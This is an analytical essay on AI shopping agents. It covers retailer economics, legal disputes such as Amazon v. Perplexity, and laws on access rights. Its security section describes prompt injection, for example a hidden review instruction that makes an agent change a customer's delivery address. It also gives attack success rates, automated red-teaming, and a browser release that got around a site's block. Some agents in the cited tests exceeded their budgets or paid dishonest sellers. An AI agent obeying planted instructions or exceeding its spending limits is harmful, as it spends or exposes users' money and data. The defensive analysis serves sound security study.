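A shop could measure this by admitting an agent in a random half of its regions for two months and refusing it in the rest. If the agent placed 100 orders in the first group and total orders there rose by 50 relative to the second, half of the agent's orders would be new. The shop could then put its own value of p into the formula. Large retailers have the data and staff to run such a test, but little reason to publish the result while they are negotiating fees.

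The closest evidence comes from news publishers. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) explain that AI can reduce demand for a publisher's articles but can also send it readers. The first version of their study, released in December 2025, found that large publishers that blocked AI bots, presumably to protect themselves, lost about 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their human traffic compared with publishers that didn't block them.

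That result is a reason for caution about blocking agents, but it doesn't easily apply to shops. The publishers were blocking programs that collect pages for AI companies, not agents carrying out tasks for users. Also, a reader who follows a chatbot's link reaches the newspaper's own page and can see its ads, while a shopper who sends Muse may never see the shop's page.

### Who gains when search becomes cheap

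Shops can charge different prices for the same jacket partly because customers don't check them all. Suppose ten shops sell it at $50, $52, $54 and so on up to $68. A person who checks two at random and buys from the cheaper one will pay $55.33 on average. An agent that checks all ten will find the $50 jacket, which saves its user an average of $5.33 and takes sales from the other nine shops. The cheapest shop also gains, since it may have been hard to find before.

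Shops may respond by cutting prices, but they can also make comparison harder. Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied shops that sold computer memory through a price search engine. Customers were extremely sensitive to the price of some products. The shops protected their profits by attracting people with a cheap, basic product and then persuading them to buy a better one. An agent with firm instructions would resist that persuasion better than a person would. It could still have trouble comparing prices for a jacket if every shop gave it a different name and added a different compulsory charge at checkout.

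*The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, argues that agents can lower the costs of finding a trading partner and agreeing on terms, but can also congest a market with low-effort enquiries and encourage sellers to obscure their prices. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who studied these costs of trading. Shahidi and colleagues regard the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

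Users may not keep all the savings, either. In the two-shop example, admitting the agent reduced the shops' combined earnings by $470. Of that, $120 went to the agent's operator in fees, and the other $350 had come from ads and add-ons. Customers who would have regretted the add-ons are better off, but those who would have liked them have lost something. The sellers who paid for the ads may start paying the operator to recommend their products instead.

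Much therefore depends on who controls the agent. Rothschild and colleagues contrast an open web of agents with "agentic walled gardens", in which a large company decides which businesses its agent can deal with. Shahidi and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that work within one platform from those that work across many. Amazon's assistant can find the best jacket in Amazon's catalogue, but Amazon has little reason to make it recommend another shop that sells the same jacket for less.

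## The view that agents are not yet safe enough to admit

A site that would profit from agents' orders may still have a reason to wait. An attacker can take control of a customer's agent by planting instructions in text that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose somebody hides a message in a review of a jacket, and the agent obeys it by changing the delivery address on the customer's account. The shop receives a request with Meta's valid signature, from an agent that the customer authorized. An identity check can't catch this, and limits on the agent's permissions help only if they stop it from changing the address.

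On this view, sites are right to open slowly until operators can make such takeovers either very rare or mostly harmless.

### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Websites have long had a similar problem with databases. When a customer types "warm jacket" into a search box, the shop's software puts those words into a command in SQL, a database language. If the software pastes them in directly, an attacker can type part of a command instead of a product name, and the database will run it. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the customer's words separate from the command, so the database treats them as something to look up, whatever they contain.

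Language models have no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The user's request and the jacket review arrive in the same stream. Developers can train the model to give priority to the user, or mark the review as untrusted, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed and can't rule it out. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

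The article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its powers. David C advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the model can do when that happens. A language model may be a bad fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

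Browser agents are especially exposed to attack. Anthropic points out that every page, embedded document, advertisement and script could carry an attack, and that a hijacked agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Meta's security guidance from October 2025, the Agents Rule of Two, warns against letting an agent do all three of these things without supervision: read untrusted text, access private data, and change things or send messages. Even returning a jacket involves all three, since the agent reads the shop's pages, looks up the order and submits a form.

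### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures. The results below come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. Fable 5.2 has since succeeded this model. "Probes" are filters that inspect incoming text for hidden instructions. "Auto mode" adds a second filter that can block a dangerous action before the agent takes it.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Tries | Defenses | Attacks that succeeded |
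|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1, 10 or 15 | None specific to prompt injection | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% chance of at least one success |
| Browser tasks, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | None specific to prompt injection | 2.64% of tries, in 10 scenarios |
| Browser tasks, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | Auto mode | None |
| Screen control, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | With or without probes | 0.07% of tries, in 2 scenarios |
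| Coding, stronger attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | None specific to prompt injection | 56.87% of tries, in 38 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Probes | 12.80% of tries, in 36 scenarios |

Gray Swan, a security company, built its benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. At least one of 15 tries succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. In an earlier edition of the test, whose results Anthropic reported in July, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

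In October, OpenAI reported that one of its newer models, GPT-6 Sol, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside content, and 99.99% of direct ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). About one in 35 indirect attacks therefore worked. OpenAI and Gray Swan used different tests, so their figures don't show which model is safer.

The browser result is the most relevant to shopping, and it is encouraging that no attack succeeded in the 110 scenarios. But if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.7% per scenario could plausibly have produced the same result. The attackers had also prepared their texts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1 or its filters.

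In the coding test, an attacker that adapted eventually succeeded in nearly all 40 scenarios, even with the probes on. Gray Swan had trained this automated attacker on the same scenarios it used for the test. In the run without probes, every successful attack came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older, more easily hijacked model that takes over when a separate safety filter flags a request as possible dangerous hacking. Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in the 2,826 requests it answered itself.

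Anthropic considers these tests harsher than real life, because a real attacker doesn't know the exact setup and risks detection with each try. That is a fair point about attacks on one company's private system, but it applies less to consumer agents, because anyone can subscribe to Dots for $20 a month and practice on their own account. A single malicious page also gets another try with every agent that visits. If 0.1% of tries succeed, a page read by a million agents would hijack about a thousand of them.

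Attack success rates have nevertheless fallen fast. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, an attacker given 200 tries succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of screen-control scenarios, or 57.1% with safeguards. The equivalent figure for Fable 5.1 in September was 14%, or 2 of 14 scenarios. But more capable models aren't reliably more resistant. Without safeguards, 0.28% of browser attacks succeeded against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, about a tenth of Fable 5.1's rate.

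Security companies still find ways to compromise agents. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider it covers. PromptArmor sells assessments of this risk, so it has an interest in finding it.

### Defenses and what they cost

Developers train models to resist attacks by showing them many examples. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that improves by competing against the models it attacks. The attacker succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. In one trial, it made an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office change its prices and cancel other customers' orders. OpenAI used the attacks for training, and on the company's hardest test of direct attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol then failed one-sixth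 as often as OpenAI's best model had four months earlier. This kind of defense has no drawback that users notice, but it doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that the training didn't cover.

Filters can catch some of the remaining attacks, but they can also stop harmless errands. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, an errand that takes the agent through 40 such pages has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of at least one false alarm. A stricter filter would catch more attacks but interrupt more users. Published success rates for filters also need careful reading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

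Requiring user confirmation gives a person the chance to stop a hijacked agent before it does harm. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set for their agents and a separate check before a Dot acts. Confirmation takes time, and it protects only users who read what they approve.

The remaining approach is to design the agent so that untrusted text can't trigger a powerful action. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). If a user asks the agent to find the return address in a shop's email and book a courier, CaMeL splits the work between two models.

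1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find the shop's latest email, extract the return address, and book a courier to that address.
2. The second model reads the email and extracts the address, but it can't call any tools.
3. An ordinary program, not a model, carries out the steps. It records where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before each action.

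If the email also contains an instruction to spend the customer's gift balance, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. An attacker who controls the email could still supply a false address, so a rule could require the user's approval before a parcel goes to an address that came only from an email.

With CaMeL's protection, agents completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test with simulated email, banking and travel services, compared with 84% without it. AgentDojo's tools give predictable results, which makes it fairly easy to write the program in advance, but on a web page an agent normally has to look at the screen before it knows where to click.

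A 2026 successor, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* by Hanna Foerster and colleagues, addressed this problem by having the first model write a plan with branches for whatever the screen might show. On OSWorld, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that ran without the restriction. An attacker could still alter a page to steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. Machine interfaces are therefore safer as well as cheaper, because an agent that calls a returns function can plan its steps without reading a page full of text written by strangers.

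Other designs follow the same principle. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft's FIDES tracks the flow of untrusted information and uses fixed rules to stop it from steering the agent. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) tested a system of six cooperating agents and cut the success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. Giving each agent only the tools its role required stopped all attacks in which one agent gained another's powers. Screening text for attacks was less effective, reducing successful injections through tool results by 78%.

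### Mistakes that need no attacker

An agent can also spend money badly when nobody is trying to trick it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues built an imitation online shop and asked agents to choose a product, while randomly changing each product's position on the page, price, rating and labels. The agents' choices depended partly on position, which an ideal buyer would ignore. Models from different companies favoured different positions, so a shop couldn't correct for the bias by rearranging its page.

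The agents also avoided products labelled as sponsored and preferred those that the shop recommended. Their purchases often clustered on a few products, and a model update could shift them to different ones. A small seller might lose most of its agent customers overnight without changing anything. Sellers could also gain substantial sales by having an AI adjust their product descriptions to suit the request. This is legal salesmanship if the descriptions are true, so a security filter would have little basis for blocking it.

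In a later version of the study, Allouah and colleagues repeated the tests with newer models. The newer models did better when one product was clearly the best choice, but the position bias remained, even when the agents read plain text instead of a visual page.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which 100 customers' agents ordered food or hired tradespeople from 300 businesses' agents. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first acceptable offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Longer lists of search results didn't help, because most models still contacted only a few businesses. In tests where dishonest businesses used prompt injection, customers' agents running on GPT-4o sent them all payments, while those running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted.

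*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, tested AI agents bargaining over consumer products. Some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets, and stronger models got better deals than weaker ones. A user with a weaker agent could therefore lose money to a shop with a stronger one, even if neither agent malfunctioned.

All these experiments began with models from 2025 or earlier, which current ones have far surpassed, and the simulated sellers were often simpler than real ones. The results matter more to users than to sites, because a shop loses little when an agent picks the second-best jacket, unless the customer returns it or disputes the charge. They are a better argument for letting users review purchases than for keeping agents out.

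### Why attacks on sites also block honest agents

Sites have to defend against attackers' agents as well as hijacked ones. AI-assisted cyberattacks increased in autumn 2026, and some of the tools look much like a customer's agent. For example, both a customer's agent and a program that tries stolen passwords at a shop's sign-in page may run in a data centre, work at machine speed and arrive without a cookie.

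More attacks can make it rational to block honest agents even if those agents haven't changed. Suppose the shop that breaks even when 20% of orders are fraudulent gets 1,000 automated visitors it can't tell apart, of which 900 are customers' agents and 100 are attackers. At 10% fraud, the shop should admit them all. If the number of attackers triples, their share rises to 300 in 1,200, or 25%, and the shop should refuse the whole group, including the 900 customers' agents.

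The shop could avoid this by separating the two kinds of visitor. If the 900 honest agents signed their requests and the attackers couldn't obtain a trusted operator's signature, the shop could admit the agents and block the attackers. A criminal could still get in by opening an account with a well-known operator, but the operator can close that account.

It is hard to say how many of the autumn's failures came from this kind of tightening. Meta launched Muse in the same weeks that the attacks increased, so a site that strengthened its anti-bot system in October could have been responding to either. A shop that requires a phone code at every sign-in, for example, stops both hosted agents and attackers with stolen passwords.

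### The argument for admitting agents now

Opponents of blocking point out that people are easy to deceive too, and shops don't refuse them as customers for that reason. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of a US health system who received simulated phishing emails over eight months. About 10% clicked on a phishing link in the first month, and more than half had clicked on at least one by the end.

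Comparing agents with people who fall for phishing emails is useful but incomplete. Clicking on a link is a smaller mistake than sending money, so people's click rates can't be compared directly with the rate at which attacks on agents succeed. People also vary in what fools them, while a million copies of an agent share the same weaknesses, so text that hijacks one has a good chance of hijacking others on the same model.

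A second argument is that sites and operators can limit the damage without preventing every attack. A hijacked agent with a $60 payment token can't spend more than $60. A shop can hold an agent's order for an hour before dispatch, or refuse to ship to an address that an agent added that day. David C recommends limits of this kind, which ordinary software enforces whatever the model does. These limits work less well for private data, because nobody can reverse a leak. Cross recounts that in 2025 researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that could have let an attacker extract a company's data without the user doing anything.

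Blocking can also make things less safe. If a shop turns away agents that identify themselves, some users will switch to one that poses as an ordinary browser and give it their password. The shop then has the same agent in the same account, but can't detect or limit it. Something similar happened with budgeting apps, which for years collected customers' bank passwords and signed in as them. In 2015, several large US banks temporarily cut the apps off, and customers complained. Banks and apps later moved much of this traffic to connections that used tokens with limited access. The blocks may have hastened that change, but they could only lead to something safer once the banks offered another way to connect.

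### What loss rate would be acceptable

A reasonable rule is to admit agents to a task when the expected loss is no larger than the losses people already accept for similar tasks. The expected loss per errand from hijacking is:

expected loss = hostile texts met per errand × chance that the agent obeys one × most it can lose

Suppose an agent visits 40 pages per errand, and one page in 1,000 contains an attack. The agent would then meet an average of one attack every 25 errands. The true share of pages containing attacks may be far lower on well-run shopping sites.

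| Chance that the agent obeys an attack | Expected loss per errand with a $60 limit | Expected loss per errand with access to $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.24 cents | $0.80 |
| 1% | 2.4 cents | $8.00 |
| 10% | 24 cents | $80.00 |

Card fraud, which can serve as a benchmark, costs about 7 cents per $100 spent worldwide, the Nilson Report estimates, or 4.2 cents on a $60 purchase. An agent with a $60 limit could obey up to 1.75% of the attacks it met without exceeding that loss. In the Gray Swan test, Fable 5.1 was well below this rate on a single try, while GPT-5.6 Sol was above it, at 3.1% in the earlier edition. To keep the loss to 4.2 cents, an agent with access to $20,000 could obey no more than about 0.005% of attacks, or one in 19,000. No published test is large enough to show that an agent meets that limit.

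For small purchases, ordinary mistakes may cost more than attacks. If an agent buys the wrong jacket in 2% of errands and each return costs $8, the expected loss is 16 cents per errand, nearly seven times the 2.4 cents in the middle row of the table. Most shops already accept such losses when human customers order the wrong size.

Averages can hide a danger peculiar to agents. If a thousand agents read the same infected page, they might all fall for the same trick within an hour, which rarely happens with a thousand customers. A shop that admits agents therefore needs a limit on their combined activity as well as on each order. For example, if agents' address changes suddenly rose to ten times the usual level, the shop could pause those changes but still let agents handle returns.

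## Where the views part: may a site lawfully shut an agent out?

If customers have a legal right to send an agent, a refusal like Amazon's is a temporary obstacle, and whether agents succeed depends on models, identity checks and payment. Without that right, agents can run errands only on sites that agree to it, however good the models become.

It is easy to confuse two legal questions: whether a site can sue the operator of an agent that comes in against its wishes, and whether the site has to let the agent in at all. US courts have begun to answer the first, and legislators have answered the second mainly for banks.

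### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute began before Perplexity had a browser agent. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) says that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own, which made returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop until the two companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon found that Perplexity's new browser, Comet, was signing in to customers' accounts, and blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

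The Comet browser runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) stresses that only the browser exchanges data with Amazon.

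Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself, but Comet's requests carried the same User-Agent line as Google Chrome's. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that the browser Vivaldi mostly does the same, because sites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Perplexity had another reason not to identify the agent, since Amazon had said that a label would let it block the Assistant, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Even an agent that identified itself would have been little use for returning a jacket, because Amazon's terms confined agents to the public parts of the site, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* explains.

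Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. According to Mondaq, Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

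On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies until trial. Users had given Perplexity's agent permission, but Chesney found that Amazon had not and would probably win on that ground. The order barred Perplexity's agents from customers' accounts and required the company to delete the data they had collected there. It was due to take effect on March 17 but never did. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold.

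At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user was perhaps "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. Amazon's lawyer argued that the user could not be the only one accessing the site, because the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork considers this dependence on the connection an accident of design. Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs entirely on the user's computer, and Amazon would presumably still object.

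On August 4, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. It took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and Perplexity had not entered Amazon's, because the two companies' servers had never communicated. The law punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the court classed the Assistant as a tool, so the user was the one who gained access. The court added that judges should read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's interpretation could expose its own customers to prosecution.

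Amazon also failed to persuade the court that it needed urgent protection. It had complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method. The judges thought customers would blame the Assistant for a poor choice, since they had decided to use it. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

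On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court rejected Amazon's latest request on September 10 and left the ruling in place. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges and relies on contract law instead of hacking law. In its August ruling, the appeals court only predicted who would win on the evidence so far, so new facts about how Comet works could still change the result.

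### Hosted agents and Facebook v. Power Ventures

The ruling is much less useful to Meta and OpenAI than to Perplexity, because Muse and Dots run on their operators' computers, which contact the shop directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that agents built this way carry more risk, and that the court left room for a different result when an agent has more autonomy. If a user asks for a particular jacket, it is natural to see the purchase as the user's act. It is harder to see the agent's actions that way if the user only said "lower my bills" and the agent chose which accounts to open.

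In a lawsuit over a hosted agent, a site would probably rely on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website where people could manage several social networks at once. In 2008, it encouraged its users to invite their Facebook friends, and tens of thousands of messages went out through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses.

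The court held that the users' consent had arguably been enough at first, but not after Facebook's letter. It compared Power to a man whose friend gives him the key to a safe deposit box. If he turns up with a shotgun and the bank bans him from the building, the key doesn't entitle him to go back in.

The August decision did not overturn that precedent. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, explains that the 2016 court assumed that Power accessed Facebook's servers and focused on whether it had authorization. The 2026 court ruled only on access, so it never decided whether a customer's permission can override a site's refusal, which is the most important question for hosted agents. Amazon's dispute with Meta over Muse closely resembles the Power case. In both, the users were willing, the site asked the operator to leave and blocked it, and the operator's own computers contacted the site.

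Meta could answer with a comparison from the law professor Eric Goldman's comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In the Cablevision copyright case, a cable company ran video recorders for its customers on its own premises, and the court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. By that logic, the person who sends Muse to a shop is the visitor, wherever the browser runs. But a judge could instead follow the Supreme Court, which in 2014 rejected a similar defence from Aereo, a company that rented each subscriber a tiny television aerial in its own building.

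For now, operators can reduce their legal risk by running the browser on the user's device, which also makes the agent harder for a site to recognise. But this doesn't guarantee the user control. Educated Guesswork notes that a vendor can update such a browser remotely and could make it carry out commands the user never gave.

### What sites can still do

A site's simplest remedy is to block the agent. The ruling lifted an order against Perplexity but didn't require Amazon to admit any agent, and Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks later. An operator can try to get around a block, as Perplexity did. The court did not decide whether that breaks other laws, such as the copyright rules against circumventing technical protections.

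Sites can also enforce their terms of service. According to a footnote in the August opinion, the outcome doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms with users. In September, Muse's users saw a message on Amazon saying that the agent's access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon could suspend the accounts of customers who keep using the agent. Many people would probably give up their agent rather than lose an account with saved cards, a gift balance and years of orders.

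Suing the operator for breach of contract is harder, because the contract is usually between the site and the customer. The site has to show that the operator accepted the terms too, or claim instead that the operator induced customers to break them. But contract claims can succeed where hacking law fails. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit agreed with the data company hiQ that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably wasn't unauthorized access. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

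An older claim is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, here a server. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge, a comparison site, was sending eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day to collect auction listings. This was about 1.5% of eBay's traffic, but the judge ordered Bidder's Edge to stop because eBay's service could suffer if others did the same.

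That reasoning applies well to agents, since a million of them each opening forty product pages might do harm even though one would not. It became harder to use in 2003, when California's Supreme Court decided *Intel v. Hamidi*, a case about unwanted emails to Intel's employees. The court required proof that the messages had damaged the computers or impaired how they worked, or had threatened to do so. A shop that objects to agents only because they ignore its ads would fail that test.

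### Laws that compel access

Banks in Europe once had much the same dispute with payment and budgeting apps that signed in with customers' passwords. German banks' standard terms forbade customers from entering their codes on other companies' sites. In 2016, Germany's competition authority ruled this restriction illegal because it kept rival payment services out of the market.

The EU directive PSD2 replaced this dispute over payment accounts with a regulated right of access. If a customer agrees, a bank must let a licensed company read the customer's payment account or start a payment from it. The company needs no contract with the bank but must identify itself each time. The bank can refuse only for objective reasons related to fraud or unauthorized access, and it must be able to show evidence for them.

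This took about six years. The European Commission proposed the directive in July 2013, the EU adopted it in 2015, and it applied from January 2018. The detailed rules on secure connections took effect only in September 2019. Even then, banks could choose their own technical formats, so apps had to work with many different interfaces.

Britain's competition authority went further in 2017 by ordering the nine largest banks to build interfaces to one common standard. Several banks missed the first deadline, in January 2018. The British system had a million users two years later, 10 million by July 2024 and 15 million by July 2025, more than a quarter of the country's adults. A legal right of access led to wide use, but this took years even though regulators were pushing for it and had only nine companies to organise.

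The United States has struggled to put into effect Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which requires financial companies to give consumers their own account data. The Act defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting on a consumer's behalf. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued detailed rules in October 2024 that banned banks from charging for the data, and banks sued immediately. In August 2025, the bureau reopened the rules and asked who should count as a representative and whether banks may charge. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the 2024 rules until it finished reconsidering them.

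Companies filled the gap with private deals. In July 2025, JPMorgan Chase told the companies that collect bank data for apps that it would start charging them. In September, it signed a paid agreement with Plaid, the provider that Muse now uses. An agent that uses Plaid can read a Chase customer's balance because the two companies agreed on a price.

Outside banking, the closest laws cover only parts of an errand. The EU's Digital Markets Act obliges the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give a third party chosen by the user free and continuous access to that user's data. An agent could use this access to find last month's jacket order, but not to return the jacket. In January 2026, the Commission began proceedings under the same law about how Google must open Android's features to rival AI services, but these proceedings concern phones rather than shops' websites.

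Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 comes nearer to a right for agents. It allows ministers to create schemes like open banking in other industries, in which an authorised company can also act for the customer, for example by switching a contract. Each industry needs its own regulations before companies can do this. California's privacy law already gives people a narrow right to be represented by letting them appoint an agent to ask companies to delete their data. A company can demand proof of the appointment, but it can't insist that customers always make the request themselves.

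### A right to be represented by an agent

Supporters of a general right start from the principle that people choose the software they browse with. Educated Guesswork cites the W3C's design principles, which put users' needs first when there is a conflict. It also warns that Amazon's argument would apply beyond AI, since a site could ban ad blockers in its terms and then sue the maker of any browser that included one.

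Another argument against letting sites shut agents out is fairness to customers. Executives have long had assistants to deal with shops and airlines, and a cheap agent offers something similar to people who could never afford an assistant. Sites also profit from steering customers. If Amazon can exclude any agent that ignores sponsored products, it can protect its advertising income at the expense of the agent's users.

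Goldman is more torn. If site owners could use contracts to shut out software, people might have to check each site's rules before ordinary tasks or risk serious legal trouble. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and Goldman asks why the law shouldn't support them. Site owners need the power to repel hostile visitors, though Goldman expects them to claim more than they need.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. California law has taken a similar view since 2021, banning delivery platforms from offering a restaurant's food without its agreement. The comparison is weaker when an agent acts in a customer's own account. A delivery app adds a restaurant to its own marketplace, while an agent returning a jacket for a customer is asking for something the shop already owes that customer.

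A right of entry would also take away the site's power to negotiate. A shop that had to admit all agents could no longer charge their operators for lost advertising, and would probably raise its prices or charge for returns. News publishers could lose more. The News/Media Alliance (2026) supported Amazon in the appeal, while *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined, supported Perplexity.

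Much of the disagreement is about identification. Sites say they can't manage agents that hide, and operators fear that sites will block any agent that identifies itself. Under current US law both are right, so Perplexity has little reason to label Comet as an agent. The EU's PSD2 payment rules solved the same problem by requiring an app to identify itself to the bank and barring the bank from refusing it merely for being an app.

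A similar rule for shops could start with large companies and with tasks on the customer's own account, such as returns, cancellations and checking past orders. Publishers and advertisers would keep most of what they fear losing, because the customer has already bought the product, and small shops would not have to pay to build an interface. New purchases are a harder case, since the shop has no existing obligation to the customer and may have good reasons to refuse the order.

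A court could settle the first legal question, about suing operators, by deciding whether the operator of a hosted agent "accesses" a site and, if so, whether the user's permission is enough. A ruling for the operator would weaken *Power Ventures* considerably. A court would have to decide in a second case whether a site can enforce a ban on agents against its own customers. Amazon's amended complaint may lead to a ruling on part of that question.

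Neither ruling would give agents a right of entry, because a site that loses in court can still block them. Competition law could occasionally force a dominant company to allow access, as it did with the German banks' terms, but US courts rarely order a company to deal with a rival. A general right would need a statute that requires sites to admit identified agents and lists the acceptable reasons for refusal. Without such a statute, an agent that a US shop doesn't want must either reach an agreement with the shop or keep finding ways around its blocks.

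## Where the views part: will better models close the gap, or must many parties agree first?

People who build agents disagree about how far skill alone will take an agent that has no legal right to enter a site.

One view is that agents lag because models misread ordinary pages, so machine interfaces, permission files and payment protocols are a stopgap that shops won't need once models improve. Mobile phones offer a precedent. Around 2000, companies built stripped-down versions of their sites in a special format, WML, because phones couldn't display ordinary pages. After the iPhone arrived in 2007 with a full browser, WML soon fell out of use. But most companies later redesigned their ordinary pages for small screens, so they still had some work to do.

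The rival explanation is that changing the web takes more than one company, even though a single company can improve a model. The documentation for AP2 divides a purchase among six roles: the agent, the wallet, the shop, the payment processor, the trusted surface, and the card network together with the card's issuer. If each had a 70% chance of being ready, independently of the others, all six would be ready for only 12% of purchases (0.7⁶). One company can fill several roles. If three companies, each with the same 70% chance, covered all six, the figure would rise to 34% (0.7³), whereas a better model would leave both figures unchanged.

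NIST, the US standards agency, leans towards this second explanation. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026), it says that agents' practical usefulness depends on how well they can interact with outside systems, and warns that a fragmented market could stunt adoption.

If model ability limits agents, each new model should raise task completion rates at nearly all sites at once. If lack of agreement limits them instead, rates should rise at one site or platform at a time, as each opens to agents, whichever model the agents use.

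### Why reasoning advanced first

Models improved quickly at mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a problem many times and strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple form of this, in which one program compared the model's final mathematics answers with the known ones and another ran its code against tests. During this training, an early version of the model improved its accuracy on a US high-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

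Errands are harder to check. A page may show "Return accepted", but the user won't know the return worked until the refund arrives a week later. A developer would need access to the shop's database to write a program that confirms the return was recorded, and no program can confirm that the new jacket is warm enough.

A model also needs somewhere to practise. It can attempt a mathematics problem a million times on its developer's own computers without disturbing anyone, but 16 attempts at each of 10,000 errands on live shops could leave the shops with 160,000 unwanted orders and returns. Games, like mathematics, let a model practise without affecting others. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino cite Voyager, an agent that explored the video game Minecraft and wrote code to build up its own skills without human help.

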